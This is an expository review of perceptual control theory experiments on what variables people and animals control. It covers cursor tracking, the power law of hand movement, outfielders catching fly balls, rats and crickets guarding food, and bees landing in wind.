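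One of the two participants, R.M., has Richard Marken's initials and so was probably the author, who knew both hypotheses. It would be hard to fake the right pattern of small errors, but an expert in tracking may not track the way other people do. The results can show what these two participants were doing, but two people are too few to show what people in general control in this task. *Manual Control with Pursuit Displays*, by engineers who study how people steer machines, gives a reason to expect people to differ. A display that shows the target and the controlled object separately allows operators to adopt a great variety of strategies.

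Marken also chose both candidates himself, and *Sensorimotor delays in tracking may be compensated by negative feedback control* proposes another. People lag behind a target that moves unpredictably, because their nerves and muscles take time to act, but they follow a regularly repeating target without the lag. The paper suggests that a person sees a moving target as farther along its path than it is, and controls the gap between the cursor and that extrapolated position.

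Another challenge concerns the noise that Marken added to the angle model. Gollee, Gawthrop and colleagues (2017), in *Visuo‐manual tracking*, describe evidence that people tracking a target stop responding to new information for 200 to 500 milliseconds at a time. They ask how much of the irregularity in tracking requires random noise to explain it. If these pauses account for most of the irregularity, the noise is a substitute for pauses that Marken's model leaves out.

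### Whether tracking needs a loop at all

Earlier tracking experiments in this tradition addressed a broader question. Powers's 1978 study showed that lever movements mirror a disturbance the subject can't see. *Models and their worlds* (Bourbon and Powers, 1993) compared a control model with two rival models. A person moved a handle to keep a cursor level with a pair of target bars, and the study then tested whether each model could reproduce the movements.

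The stimulus–response model set the handle at a fixed multiple of the target's position plus a constant, both taken from a regression on the person's data. The cognitive model represented theories in which the brain plans a movement and the muscles carry it out, and it perfectly repeated the target's movement during practice. The control model controlled the distance between cursor and target by moving the handle at a speed proportional to the error. Bourbon and Powers fitted the models to a first run with a regular target, then changed the conditions without changing the models. The table gives the correlation between each model's handle positions and the person's.

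| Phase | Stimulus–response | Cognitive | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Target moves regularly | .977 | .977 | .989 |
| 2. Target changes speed unpredictably | .989 | .230 | .981 |
| 3. As in 2, and a random disturbance also moves the cursor | .296 | .119 | .996 |

The cognitive model failed in the second phase because it kept moving the handle in the old rhythm. The stimulus–response model handled that change, and did slightly better than the control model, but it failed in the third phase because its output did not depend on the cursor's position. The person had not practiced with either change, and the models generated their predictions a few minutes before each run.

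Bourbon and Powers built very simple versions of the rival models themselves. They invited anyone who objected to supply better ones, and they argued that the obvious repairs, such as letting the plan adjust to what the person sees, would turn the rivals into control systems. This is a good argument that tracking involves a control loop, but it doesn't identify the variable being controlled. The target bars stayed at fixed sideways positions, so a model that controlled angle would have done just as well as theirs, which controlled distance. The correlation of .996 is also less impressive than it looks because, as with the model of the volunteer who held the knot still, any model that succeeds at the task must make nearly the same movements as the person. Only the small remaining errors can distinguish between models, and Marken compared those in 2014.

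The control model has also failed. In Runkel's introduction to his reprint of the 1993 article, Powers describes an experiment that he and Marken ran, in which the computer silently reversed the link between handle and cursor, so that every correction made the error worse. For about 0.4 seconds the model and the person both ran away from the target similarly. Then the person regained control and the model did not. Powers and Marken added a second loop that detected the runaway and reversed the direction of the first loop's action, after which the model again matched the person. Because they added this loop after the failure, the experiment can't count as a successful prediction by the new model, but it showed where the old one was incomplete.

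*A systematic evaluation of the evidence for perceptual control theory* (2020) reviewed 193 articles and found 13 studies that had simulated tracking with a model from the theory. They had 53 participants in all, or about four per study. The reviewers concluded that people counteract disturbances to keep a perception at their own reference value, and that models with several levels of control loops can simulate complicated tracking. But the studies had covered a limited range of conditions and had not modeled the theory's account of learning. The reviewers called for more comparisons between models and for tests of what people control in everyday tasks. Because the review included only studies that had fitted a model from the theory, it is better evidence that such models can fit people's tracking than that other kinds of model cannot.

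### Why hands slow down on bends

Tracking research has also suggested that some movement patterns that seem built into the mover are caused by the disturbances. In *Degrees of Freedom in Behavior*, subjects controlled a cursor in two dimensions. By choosing the disturbances, the experimenter could produce movements resembling the "coordinative structures" that other theories use to explain coordinated movement. A model with a separate control loop for each dimension simulated these movements accurately. In 2017, Marken and Shaffer went further and challenged one of the best-known regularities in the study of movement.

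People slow down when they draw a sharp bend. In 1983 Lacquaniti and colleagues found that the hand's speed is roughly proportional to the cube root of the curve's radius, a relation called the power law of movement. The hand therefore moves about twice as fast on an arc with eight times the radius. According to *Biological kinematics* (Fraser, Di Luca and Cook, 2025), 883 articles had cited the 1983 paper by the end of 2024, and researchers have reported the law in walking, eye movements and the crawling of fruit-fly larvae. Many of these researchers take it as a clue to how the brain or the muscles produce movement.

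Marken and Shaffer argued that the law is a behavioral illusion. From the standard formulas for speed and radius they derived

V = R^(1/3) × D^(1/3)

where D is a quantity computed from the velocity and acceleration of the movement. The equation is true of any curved path, whoever or whatever produced it. Researchers usually fit speed against radius alone and leave out D. The exponent they find will then differ from 1/3 by an amount that depends only on how closely D and R vary together. So, Marken and Shaffer concluded, an exponent near 1/3 comes from the calculation and reveals nothing about how the movement came about.

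Zago and colleagues, and separately Taylor, published rebuttals. The dispute depends on how D relates to R. If someone traces an ellipse at constant speed, the equation still holds because D rises exactly as R falls, but speed no longer depends on radius and the fitted exponent is 0. The equation is therefore compatible with any exponent, and an exponent near 1/3 appears only if D is almost unrelated to R. *The speed–curvature power law in Drosophila larval locomotion*, an earlier study of the larvae, makes the same point more simply. A hand could move along a fixed path in infinitely many ways, so something must make people choose the one that follows the power law. Zago and colleagues also gave examples of physical motion that break the law, including the orbits of planets. Marken and Shaffer checked the orbits and agreed.

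In their 2018 reply, Marken and Shaffer reported their own experiment, in which a person used a mouse to move a cursor in an ellipse while a random disturbance pushed the cursor. The cursor's path had an exponent of 0.3, close to the law. The mouse's path had an exponent of 0.05, and radius explained only 1 percent of the variation in its speed. A control model that produced such cursor paths matched the person's mouse movements with a correlation of .998. They inferred that the law does not reveal how the movement is produced, since the hand movements that produced the cursor's path did not follow the law.

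The experiment supports the claim that people control the path they see and let the hand do whatever that requires, as the person moving the knot in a circle did. It undermines the claim that the law comes from the calculation, because Marken and Shaffer calculated the exponents for the mouse and the cursor in the same way and got very different answers. They attribute the difference to the paths themselves, in which D and R are related differently. But movement scientists were originally asking why people produce a visible path in which D and R are nearly unrelated. Taylor similarly objected that the research questions would remain even if Marken and Shaffer were right.

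A control loop can produce the power law relating speed to curvature without having it as a goal. In *Hierarchical Control of Visually-Guided Movements in a 3D-Printed Robot Arm*, the robot's reference position moved around an ellipse at constant speed, so the reference did not follow the law. At low speeds the arm's speed stayed close to the reference's. At the highest speed the arm could not keep up, and its movement followed the law with an exponent close to 1/3. Someone who observed only the fast movements might have concluded that the arm was controlling its speed according to the curve.

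The origin of the law is still unsettled. Fraser and colleagues list the statistical illusion as one of three views, alongside explanations based on the nervous system and on the mechanics of the body. They also warn that common methods of analysis can make noise, even random wandering, appear to obey the law. This problem comes from how researchers process their recordings and is separate from the equation that Marken and Shaffer relied on, so it gives their suspicion some independent support.

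Marken and Shaffer also propose D as a candidate for the controlled variable. In a 1992 experiment by Viviani and Stucchi, people pressed keys to adjust a moving spot of light until its speed looked uniform. They settled on an exponent of about 0.33, so the spot actually slowed on the bends. Keeping D constant produces exactly this motion. People who draw may therefore be keeping D constant and perceiving the result as steady movement. Marken and Shaffer acknowledge that closely related quantities could also explain the finding, and that choosing between them would require the test for the controlled variable.

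## What a fielder controls when catching a fly ball

Few psychologists outside perceptual control theory look for controlled variables. Marken (2001), in *More Mind Readings*, named research on baseball outfielders as an exception. Researchers in that field assume that a fielder gets to the ball by controlling some visual aspect of its movement, and since the 1990s they have disagreed about which one. Some have altered the ball's flight to find out, which comes close to the test for the controlled variable.

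### The view from the outfield

The elevation angle of a fly ball is the angle between the horizontal and the fielder's line of sight to the ball. The tangent of this angle is the ball's height above the fielder's eyes divided by its horizontal distance from the fielder. *Plant Bioinspired Ecological Robotics* illustrates the tangent with an imaginary upright screen in front of the fielder. If the screen is one meter away, the tangent equals the height in meters above eye level at which the ball appears on it.

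Suppose a batter hits a ball from eye height with an upward speed of 20 meters per second and a forward speed of 15. Without air resistance, and with gravity reducing the upward speed by 10 meters per second every second, the ball returns to eye height after four seconds, 60 meters from the batter. The table gives the tangent for three fielders who stand still.

| Time after the hit | Too near the batter (50 m) | Right spot (60 m) | Too far away (70 m) |
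|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 2 seconds | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 3 seconds | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

If a fielder is standing where the ball will come down, the tangent of the ball's elevation angle rises at a constant rate. If the fielder is too close to the batter, the tangent rises faster and faster, and the ball will pass overhead. If the fielder is too far back, it rises more and more slowly, and the ball will drop in front. This speeding up or slowing down is the ball's optical acceleration, and a fielder could use it to decide which way to run.

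The same relation holds for a moving fielder. Someone who starts at 70 meters and runs in at a steady 2.5 meters per second reaches the 60-meter mark at the same time as the ball, and sees the tangent rise by 0.29 every second. This fielder doesn't need to know the ball's distance, its speed or the strength of gravity.

### Rival candidates

Chapman worked out this geometry in the *American Journal of Physics* in 1968, and it led to the candidate called optical acceleration cancellation. According to this account, the fielder runs forward or back to keep the ball's optical acceleration at zero. It covers only balls hit straight at the fielder and does not explain how the fielder runs sideways.

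McBeath, Shaffer and Kaiser proposed a different candidate in *Science* in 1995. To a fielder, a ball hit to one side appears to rise and move sideways at the same time. They suggested that the fielder runs so that the ball appears to follow a straight line, called a linear optical trajectory. The tangent of the ball's elevation angle then stays proportional to the tangent of its sideways angle from home plate. If these tangents are 0.2 and 0.1 at one moment, the sideways tangent must be 0.3 when the elevation tangent reaches 0.6.

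McLeod, Reed and Dienes published a generalized version of acceleration cancellation in 2006 that treats the vertical and horizontal directions separately. In their model, the fielder keeps the elevation angle growing at a decreasing rate, and independently keeps the rate of turning needed to watch the ball constant, at zero or another value. The researchers could not distinguish the paths of a simulated fielder that followed both rules from those of real fielders.

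Marken's candidate is optical velocity, the rate at which the elevation angle changes. His model keeps this rate at a reference value and also controls how far the ball lies to one side of straight ahead. This differs slightly from Chapman's candidate, which uses the tangent of the angle. For a fielder in the right spot, the tangent rises by 1/3 every second, while the angle grows by 18 degrees in the first second, 15 in the second and 11 in the third. A fielder who kept the angle growing at a constant rate would therefore have to leave that spot and come back to it. Marken (2001) compared models that controlled optical velocity, optical acceleration and a straight path, and reported that the velocity model fitted real fielders best.

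In all of these accounts, fielders adjust continuously to what they see. They might instead predict early where the ball will land and run there. Postma, den Otter and Zaal (2014), in *Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball While Running*, cite Chodosh and colleagues for the claim that a great center fielder like Willie Mays looked at the ball, predicted its landing place, ran there at full speed and waited.

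### Why ordinary catches don't separate them

As the ball's height above the fielder's eye falls to zero, its elevation angle can stay above horizontal only if its horizontal distance from the fielder also falls to zero. So any rule that keeps the angle between horizontal and vertical until the ball arrives will bring the fielder to the right place. A successful catch is therefore compatible with many candidates for the controlled variable.

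The running paths are not much better for telling the two strategies apart. A fielder who cancels optical acceleration by running in from 70 meters is 67.5, 65, 62.5 and 60 meters from the batter after one, two, three and four seconds. A fielder who keeps the angle growing by 15 degrees a second would be at 71, 65, 60 and 60 meters. The paths differ by only a few steps, and the time real fielders take to react and pick up speed could hide that difference.

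In 2002 two teams tried to find out what fielders control by studying balls that nobody could have caught, reasoning that a fielder who fails has not canceled all the relevant information. Shaffer and McBeath plotted these flights as the running fielders saw them. The ball's path stayed straight for longer than its optical acceleration stayed constant, so they concluded that fielders control straightness. McLeod, Reed and Dienes replotted the same flights and noticed that the paths curved downward, as if the ball were going to fall short, when it was going overhead. The tangent of the elevation angle rose faster and faster, which correctly indicated a ball going overhead, so they concluded that fielders rely on optical acceleration.

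Marken's *Doing Research on Purpose* (2014) reprints his 2005 reply, which rejected both conclusions. He argued that what a running fielder sees depends on the fielder's movement as much as the ball's, even when the ball is out of reach. He simulated a fielder that controlled optical velocity and sideways displacement, and had it chase uncatchable balls. From this fielder's view, the ball's path was almost straight with a slight downward curve, and the tangent of its elevation angle rose faster and faster. These were the patterns the two teams had cited as evidence, but the simulated fielder controlled neither team's variable.

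Marken then applied the test to his simulation as if he did not know how it worked. He pushed the ball from side to side in flight, as a strong, regular wind would, and the simulated fielder still caught it. The sideways part of the ball's path followed the disturbance with a correlation of .98, so the fielder was not keeping the path straight. If it had been, its running would have canceled the pushes. The ball's displacement from straight ahead had a correlation of −.01 with the disturbance, so this variable passed the test.

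This demonstration shows that the test can recover an answer the experimenter already knows. It isn't evidence about people, and Marken acknowledged that his pushes were far larger than any a real ball would undergo. He also pointed out a problem with the vertical direction that the demonstration did not address. Most disturbances that change the ball's optical acceleration also change its optical velocity, so a fielder who cancels one effect will largely cancel the other. Uncatchable balls don't help separate the two, because they overwhelm any attempt at control. Marken suggested using virtual reality to add disturbances that affect only one candidate variable at a time.

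### Changing the ball in mid-flight

Zaal and Michaels (2003), working outside the theory, had reached a similar view of what evidence was needed. They observed that people can detect the information in Chapman's strategy and that their running is consistent with it, but argued that only manipulating the information directly can show that people use it. They had participants intercept virtual balls in a room-sized display, or judge whether the balls would pass behind them.

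The best-known experiment of this kind is Fink, Foo and Warren's *Catching fly balls in virtual reality* (2009). According to Brown Alumni Magazine's *How to Catch a Fly Ball* (2010), the participants were eight varsity baseball players and four softball players. Each wore a head-mounted display and ran freely in a space forty feet square while the researchers recorded the positions of the head and glove. On some trials, the ball left its normal curved path partway through and continued in a straight line, which no real ball could do.

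Changing the ball's flight partway through can help show which variable a fielder controls. Suppose gravity stops acting on the ball after 2.5 seconds, when it is already on its way down. The ball then descends at a constant speed and stays up longer. For a fielder standing at the original landing place, the tangent of the ball's elevation angle after 3.5 seconds is 1.83 instead of the 1.17 of normal flight. A fielder who cancels optical acceleration has to back away at once, but one who predicted the landing place from the early flight has no reason to move. The change also distinguishes acceleration cancellation from the straight-path rule. When the ball's apparent height changes abruptly, a fielder who is keeping the path straight must adjust the sideways angle to match, whereas one who controls the two directions independently can keep running sideways as before.

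The players ran forward and backward as acceleration cancellation predicted. Their movements fitted neither the straight-path rule nor the theory that fielders predict a landing place. Brown University (2010) reported Warren's view that the result contradicts popular theories in which people carry a model of the world and its physical laws in their heads. The experiment makes it hard to believe that fielders settle on a landing place early and then ignore the ball. It is less decisive about the theory that fielders control optical velocity, which was not among the three that Fink and colleagues set out to test.

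Supporters of the straight path still defend it, but they have narrowed the disagreement. Wang, McBeath and Sugar (2015) accept that fielders cancel optical acceleration in virtual reality, and even with pop-ups, which are high balls whose flight can be far from a parabola. They treat the straight path as an extension of acceleration cancellation to balls that also move sideways, so the remaining dispute is about the sideways part.

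A Frisbee can swerve in flight, which disturbs the catcher's view of it without any action by an experimenter. In 2004 Shaffer and colleagues studied how dogs catch Frisbees. When a Frisbee swerved sharply, two straight segments could describe its path from the dog's viewpoint, and in one case three. Marken objected that three segments would also fit the wobbling path that his simulated fielder saw, although that fielder was not controlling straightness. His objection is strong, because enough straight segments will fit any curve. Unless the theory that the dog keeps the path straight also predicts when it will switch from one line to another, a bend in the path can't count against the theory. In Marken's *The Frisbee Catching Simulation*, the model that had matched baseball fielders also produced paths resembling those of the dogs, though a similar resemblance had already proved misleading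 for baseballs.

In *Chasin' choppers*, Shaffer, Marken and colleagues (2013) later had people pursue toy helicopters, because a helicopter's unpredictable flight affects the proposed optical variables in different ways. This makes helicopters a much better test than ordinary fly balls, whose smooth curve lets a fielder satisfy several rules at once.

### Fielders in altered gravity

*The predictive outfielder* (Aguado and López-Moliner, 2025) revived prediction in a different form, proposing that people combine what they see with two things they already know, the strength of gravity and the size of the ball. A ball's time in the air is twice its upward speed divided by gravity. The fielder can't see the upward speed directly, but can judge the ball's distance from its known size and how large it looks. Multiplying that distance by the initial growth rate of the elevation angle gives the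 upward speed. In the example, the angle initially grows by a third of a radian per second and the ball is 60 meters away, so its upward speed is 20 meters per second and it stays in the air for about four seconds.

If gravity were 11 m/s² instead of 10, the ball would come down after 3.64 seconds, but a fielder who assumed the usual value would still expect it after four. A fielder who only cancels optical acceleration assumes nothing about gravity, so the two accounts should predict different behavior when gravity changes.

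The experiment used a head-mounted display. A virtual soccer ball took off 40 meters away and came down three meters from the participant's starting point, in one of ten directions. Gravity was normal, 10 percent stronger or 10 percent weaker, and the ball's size varied by the same proportions. The ball vanished after 90 percent of its flight. Participants headed for the place where they expected it to land and pressed a button when they thought it had returned to eye height. Twelve people each saw 900 flights, and the researchers discarded one person's data because the eye tracking was too noisy.

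Under stronger gravity, the participants' paths shifted away from the ball, as expected if they overestimated the time left. The acceleration-cancelling model predicted a shift toward the ball, and adding adjustable parameters did not remove the mismatch. The predictive model accounted for 98 percent of the variation in average running speed both sideways and in depth, compared with 94 percent sideways and 96 percent in depth for the acceleration-cancelling model. The predictive model fitted best when its value for gravity was a weighted average of 19 percent Earth's gravity and 81 percent simulated gravity, so the participants had apparently adapted to most of the change.

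The percentages alone would be weak evidence, since both models fit well. The direction of the shift is better evidence, because the two models predict different directions. But the participants moved only a few meters and did not catch anything. Aguado and López-Moliner also averaged the paths over people before fitting the models, which could hide differences between individuals.

They argue that their findings do not conflict with those of Fink and colleagues, because the two models make almost the same predictions unless gravity changes. That explanation is not entirely convincing, because the earlier experiment in effect removed gravity when it switched the ball from a curve to a straight line at constant speed. Running the predictive model on those altered flights would show whether it also predicts that fielders back away when they should.

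The predictive fielder is still a control system. The model repeatedly estimates its distance from the landing place and the time left, and sets its speed to the distance divided by the time. In perceptual control theory, the controlled variable is this estimated distance, and its reference value is zero. Prediction is part of how the fielder perceives this variable, much as in the earlier proposal that people track an extrapolated target. So the 2009 result counts against a prediction made only once, but not necessarily against one that the fielder keeps updating.

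*Catching What We Can't See* (Bosco and colleagues, 2012) also found signs that prediction and feedback control coexist. Participants used a mouse to slide a pictured outfielder sideways on a computer screen, under a ball that sometimes changed its motion or disappeared. *Interception of visible and occluded ballistic trajectories* (2026) used a similar scene and sometimes removed gravity from the ball's descent 1.25 or 1.75 seconds before landing, while magnetic pulses disrupted selected areas of the participant's brain. Participants in both studies saw the flight from the side, as a spectator would. These scenes can show whether people extrapolate a ball's motion, but they can't distinguish between the candidate optical variables because they don't include the elevation angle from the fielder's own eyes.

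### An objection from ecological psychology

Many of the researchers who proposed these variables belong to ecological psychology, a tradition founded by James Gibson that studies what information the surroundings make available to a moving creature. Andrew Wilson, an ecological psychologist, criticized Powers's theory in *A Quick Review and Analysis of Perceptual Control Theory* (2016). He agrees that behavior is a closed loop, but he argues that the theory has no account of what perceptual information is or of which information a given task creates. Without one, he says, a modeler can insert any variable that fits the data, and the resulting model describes behavior without explaining it.

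Wilson doubted Marken's velocity account of fielding on these grounds. His main example was a task in which people turn two flags by hand. People who keep the flags moving in opposition often slip into moving them symmetrically as they speed up, and Marken had acknowledged that his model did not reproduce this switch. Wilson thought this was clearly because Marken had built the model to control quantities that people don't control.

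Marken replied in the comments below the post. He said that a theory should be judged by how well it accounts for data, and that its equations severely constrain his model. He offered the search for controlled variables as a guide to discovery. Another defender added that Powers had described eleven levels of perception, from simple intensities to principles and system concepts, and that researchers work out the details task by task. Marken also challenged Wilson to produce a working model that could move the flags symmetrically or in opposition when the hand movements were neither symmetrical nor opposed. Wilson cited a model by Bingham that he said was built on the right information, but Marken did not accept that it could do this.

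The history of fly-ball research favors Wilson on where candidate variables come from. Nobody would have arrived at the tangent of the elevation angle by reading Powers's list of levels. It came from the mechanics of a thrown object, and the test can only eliminate candidates that someone has thought of. But careful analysis of the available information did not settle which variable fielders control. It produced both a constant rate of rise and a straight path, and researchers could not choose between them until they disturbed the ball's flight and watched what the fielders acted to maintain. An analysis of optics may also miss candidates, since the one that did best in altered gravity depends partly on what the fielder knows about falling objects.

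### How many variables a fielder uses

The evidence is strongest against the idea that the fielder predicts the landing place once and never revises it. The virtual-reality results cast doubt on the straight path as a general rule, and its more flexible version, which allows a new line after each swerve, is difficult to test. Optical acceleration has the most support for running forward and back, but the gravity experiment has made a continually updated landing place a serious alternative. Marken's optical velocity also remains possible, because the virtual-reality experiments with altered flights were not designed to distinguish it from optical acceleration.

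Most of the surviving accounts need at least two variables, because a fielder has to get both the depth and the sideways position right. Postma, den Otter and Zaal note that several researchers now pair acceleration cancellation with a rule for the ball's bearing, the horizontal direction in which the fielder sees it. In one version the fielder keeps that direction constant, and in another the fielder keeps its rate of change constant. Similarly, a model with separate horizontal and vertical loops could reproduce the movements of the person holding the knot over the dot.

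Fielders may not control the same pair of variables on every play. Wilson and Golonka (2013), in *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is*, suggest that fielders cancel acceleration or keep the path straight depending on where they stand relative to the ball. *Computational elements of natural vision*, a 2025 review, asks how a fielder would decide when to switch. It points to a model by Belousov and colleagues in which a single calculation of the best movement under uncertainty produces the different strategies. Aguado and López-Moliner describe the model as relying on prediction when there is little time to watch the ball and on continuous adjustment otherwise. If the model is right, experiments that used only long, high flights would identify a different controlled variable from experiments that used only short ones.

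Fielders also have to decide whether to run for a catch. Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, concluded that people do not base this judgment on optical acceleration cancellation. That rule describes how to reach a ball, but because running speed is limited, a fielder needs more information to know that a ball is out of range. A fielder who gives up while the ball is in the air and jogs to where it will bounce has changed goals, and from then on the test would rule out every candidate variable.

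Individual fielders may differ too, and Marken thought it worth asking whether controlling some variables leads to better catching than controlling others.

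## Rats guarding food and other animals that cannot be asked

In most of the experiments so far, somebody knew the goal or had set it. The person holding the knot still was following an instruction, the coin player had written down a pattern, and the fielders had agreed to try for the ball. With a rat, the experimenter has no instruction or written answer to check against. The experimenter can still run the test, since the coin game needs no speech, but can only check a conclusion by predicting what that rat or another animal will do next.

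Powers (1971), in *A feedback model for behavior*, made an early prediction of this kind by reanalyzing an experiment by Verhave in which rats pressed a bar to avoid electric shocks. A rat's pressing changes the stimulation it receives, so a plot of pressing against the shock schedule can produce the behavioral illusion. Powers therefore described the rat and the apparatus with separate functions, fitted the model to one rat, and used it to predict the pressing of another rat in an altered experiment. The typical error was less than one press a minute. Predicting a second animal under new conditions is a stricter check than fitting a curve to the first. But Powers had assumed that the rats were controlling the stimulation they received, and one good prediction doesn't rule out that they were controlling a closely related quantity.

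### Keeping a robber at a distance

When a hungry rat is holding food, another rat will often come up alongside and reach for it. The holder swerves sideways with the food. Bell and Pellis (2011), in *A cybernetic perspective on food protection in rats*, proposed that the dodger has a simple goal, which is to bring the distance between the two rats' noses up to a preferred value and keep it there. That distance is the candidate for the controlled variable. Bell's doctoral thesis, *Control in living systems* (2013), describes the experiment in detail and extends it to other cases.

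Earlier researchers had thought that the dodger chooses the angle of its turn in advance, based on how long the food will take to eat and which rat is trying to steal it. Bell doubted that a rat could do such a calculation in a fraction of a second. A robber would also learn to beat a dodge that was always at the same angle, yet robbers rarely succeed. If rats plan the turn, the angle should be much the same in the same circumstances, and the distance should vary. If they control the distance, the angle should vary with the robber's movements.

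Bell tested seven male rats, each against a larger and a smaller cagemate, in a clear cylinder 40 centimeters across. The rats ate two foods of similar size that took different amounts of time to eat. Bell filmed them from below and measured 36 dodges for each rat (34 for one), all away from the walls. The dodger's angle correlated with the robber's angle at .45, while the distance between the noses had almost no correlation with the robber's angle (−.06). To compare how much the distance and the dodger's angle varied, Bell used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. It averaged .31 for the distance and .41 for the angle, and was lower for the distance in all seven rats.

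These results count against a turn of fixed size, but the case for control of distance is weaker. The coefficient of variation depends on the mean as well as the spread, so distances of 8, 10 and 12 centimeters have half the coefficient of movements of 3, 5 and 7 centimeters, although both vary by the same amount. The stability factor would not help either. If the dodger did nothing, the robber would reach the food every time and the distance would always be close to zero, so the expected variance would be tiny. The evidence for control has to come from how the dodger adjusts its movement when the robber moves differently.

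The correlation between the two rats' angles doesn't supply this evidence, because the robber, chasing the food, turns along with the dodger. The angles would be correlated even if the dodger ignored the robber and the robber did all the following. The test requires a disturbance that the experimenter sets, such as a mechanical robber moving on a programmed path.

Another of Bell's findings fits control less well than it first appears. The distance at the end of the dodge was related to the distance when the robber gave up, even after Bell allowed for the distance at the start. Bell took this as a sign that the dodger was using up-to-date information about the robber. But a rat that wants a gap of 10 centimeters should move another 4 if the robber stops when the gap is 6, and another 2 if the robber stops when it is 8. The final distance would be 10 both times, so it would be unrelated to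 the distance when the robber gave up. A rat that always ran another 3 centimeters would finish at 9 and 11, which is closer to the pattern Bell found.

Bell replies that the reference value itself changes. Rats began to dodge at different distances depending on the food, and individual rats stopped at different distances. A changing reference value is plausible and could produce the relation between the earlier and later distances. But Bell also allows the robber's movements to alter the reference value during the dodge. Unless the theory specifies by how much, any final distance could count as the one the rat wanted.

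### Crickets and simulated rats

Bell then ran a similar experiment with 33 pairs of female field crickets, which hold food in their jaws, leaving all six legs free to escape. The defenders ran away over distances ranging from less than 1 centimeter to 31 centimeters, and these distances were correlated with how far the robber traveled, although biologists had often thought that insects' rapid defensive movements are ballistic, meaning that the insect can't adjust them once they begin.

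Bell also wrote a computer simulation with two "rats" in a circular arena. The defender stayed where it was unless the robber came within a minimum distance, and then it wandered partly at random until the gap was large enough again. The robber headed for the food, tried five times to get it, and then left. The defender's movements looked like dodging, although it had not been programmed to dodge. The table compares the path lengths of the real and simulated animals.

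| Measure | Rats | Crickets dodging | Crickets running | Simulated rats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of robber's path with defender's path | .51 | .55 | .73 | .81 |
| Correlation of robber's path with distance | −.08 | .01 | −.05 | .29 |
| Coefficient of variation: defender's path | .46 | .45 | .47 | .47 |
| Coefficient of variation: robber's path | .87 | .76 | .87 | .56 |
| Coefficient of variation: distance | .39 | .34 | .19 | .27 |

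Scientific American's *Cricket Fight Club* concluded that the same rules govern food guarding in rats and crickets. But the crickets' results depend on the direction of the robber's approach. When the robber came from the front, the defender always pivoted, and the length of its path correlated at only .23 with the robber's. The final distance correlated at .89 with how far the defender moved. A ballistic turn of varying size would give the same result. Bell's explanation is that a pivot takes the food away faster than the robber can follow. If that is right, the robber hardly disturbed the distance after the turn began, so these encounters can't show whether the cricket would have compensated. Approaches from the side are better evidence, because the robber could keep up and the two paths correlated at .83.

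The simulation shows that a rule about minimum distance is enough to produce the pattern. Bell acknowledges that the result is in some ways trivial, because the program contained the rule. She analyzed only 20 of the simulation's 247 recorded encounters, so a correlation has to exceed .44 to be statistically significant. The .29 in the table is therefore weak evidence that the distance was unrelated to the robber's path, even in a system known to control distance. Bell didn't simulate a defender that turned through a preset angle, which would have been a useful comparison.

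Another of Bell's analyses resembles the step of the test in which the experimenter blocks the system's perception. She used recordings of rats whose whiskers other researchers had shaved off, and of rats that had also lost their eyes shortly after birth. If the dodger senses the robber's distance by whiskers and sight, removing both should destroy its control of that distance, but the two animals' paths still correlated at .77, compared with .80 for intact rats, and the distance was still unrelated to the robber's path. Bell sees this as proof that the system is robust. In the test, however, it would be a reason to look for another sense, such as smell, or for another candidate for the controlled variable.

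The blind rats also started to dodge when the robber was closer, as they might if they detected it late. But the labels on the old recordings were unclear, and Bell worked out which rats were blind by comparing their starting distances with the published ones, so the shorter distance is partly a product of how she sorted the animals.

### Where the candidates come from

Bell's thesis also describes how to find a candidate variable when none is obvious. One method is to record an animal's movements in a notation originally devised for dance, relating each body part to the rest of the body, a partner and the surroundings, and look for whatever stays constant. Fighting male sage-grouse stand shoulder to shoulder and strike with their wings. The notation showed that they keep this position while moving forward, backward and in circles, because each bird's movements block the other from a better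 angle. An observer who saw only the steps could easily miss this, as Willett's viewers missed the knot.

A variable that stays constant may be controlled, but constancy alone does not show that it is. Bell cites a 2009 study by Pellis, Gray and Cade of the "judder", a back-and-forth movement male crickets make when they confront each other. The crickets keep their bodies parallel to the ground however steeply it slopes. Sloping the ground is a good disturbance because on a flat surface, a cricket keeping its body horizontal looks the same as one keeping it parallel to the ground. A cricket with its legs locked in one position would also stay parallel to a slope, so the evidence for control is that the crickets varied their movements to keep their posture.

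Bell similarly suggests that animals that spontaneously line up with the Earth's magnetic field may be controlling their direction relative to it. To test this, an experimenter would have to turn the field or the animal and see whether the animal moved back into line.

### Honeybees in the wind

Jones, Grice and Abramson (2025), in *Living Control Systems*, applied the theory to honeybees. They trained 14 bees to land on an orange disc holding a drop of sugar solution, then placed a small fan 20 centimeters away that blew at 3.6 meters per second. Each bee had three trials with the fan off, then three with it on in each of three positions. Thirteen of the bees landed on every trial. The researchers had video of 114 landings with the fan on, and in 111 of them the bee made its final approach into the wind, wherever the fan stood.

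Jones and colleagues say the controlled variable is the distance between the bee and the food, with a reference value of zero. But their criterion for control, that "the organism changes its behavior due to a disturbance", is too loose. The test also requires the change in behavior to cancel most of the disturbance's effect on the variable.

Suppose a disturbance would move some variable by 10 units if the animal did nothing. One animal flinches and reduces the movement to 9 units, another panics and increases it to 15, and a third reduces it to 0.1. All three respond to the disturbance, but if these proportions hold for disturbances of every size, their stability factors are 0.19, −1.25 and 0.9999, and only the third is controlling the variable well. The flinch might still serve a goal, such as protecting the animal's eyes, but the experimenter would have to propose that goal and test it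 separately.

The unsuccessful bee tried many times to land in the wind but never managed it in eight trials. By the paper's criterion, it was controlling its distance from the food, though it never brought that distance to zero. It may have had the same goal as the others but been too weak for the wind. Testing it with a slower fan would have helped to settle this.

The other bees did more than react to the wind, because they reached the food despite it. But Jones and colleagues counted landings and approaches and did not measure the distance from moment to moment, so they could not compare how it changed with how it would have changed without control. The bees could also have reached the food by controlling another variable, just as a fielder can catch a ball by controlling different variables. The paper mentions earlier research that found that a landing bee keeps the image of the surface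 expanding at a constant rate. For a bee flying straight at a target, this rate is roughly its speed divided by its distance. A bee that keeps the ratio at 2 per second flies at 40 centimeters per second when it is 20 centimeters away, and at 4 centimeters per second when it is 2 centimeters away. A gust from behind would raise the ratio, so a bee that controls it should slow down.

The direction of approach relative to the wind is another candidate, since it stayed the same when the fan moved. But a tailwind may just make landing difficult. The researchers described the only landing with a tailwind as haphazard. They also counted an approach only when the bee was facing the target and flying in the airstream, most of which lies downwind of the target, so their count could exaggerate the bees' preference for flying into the wind. They recommend that future experiments film from directly above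 and raise the wind speed until the bees give up. Tracks from above would let them calculate a stability factor for each candidate.

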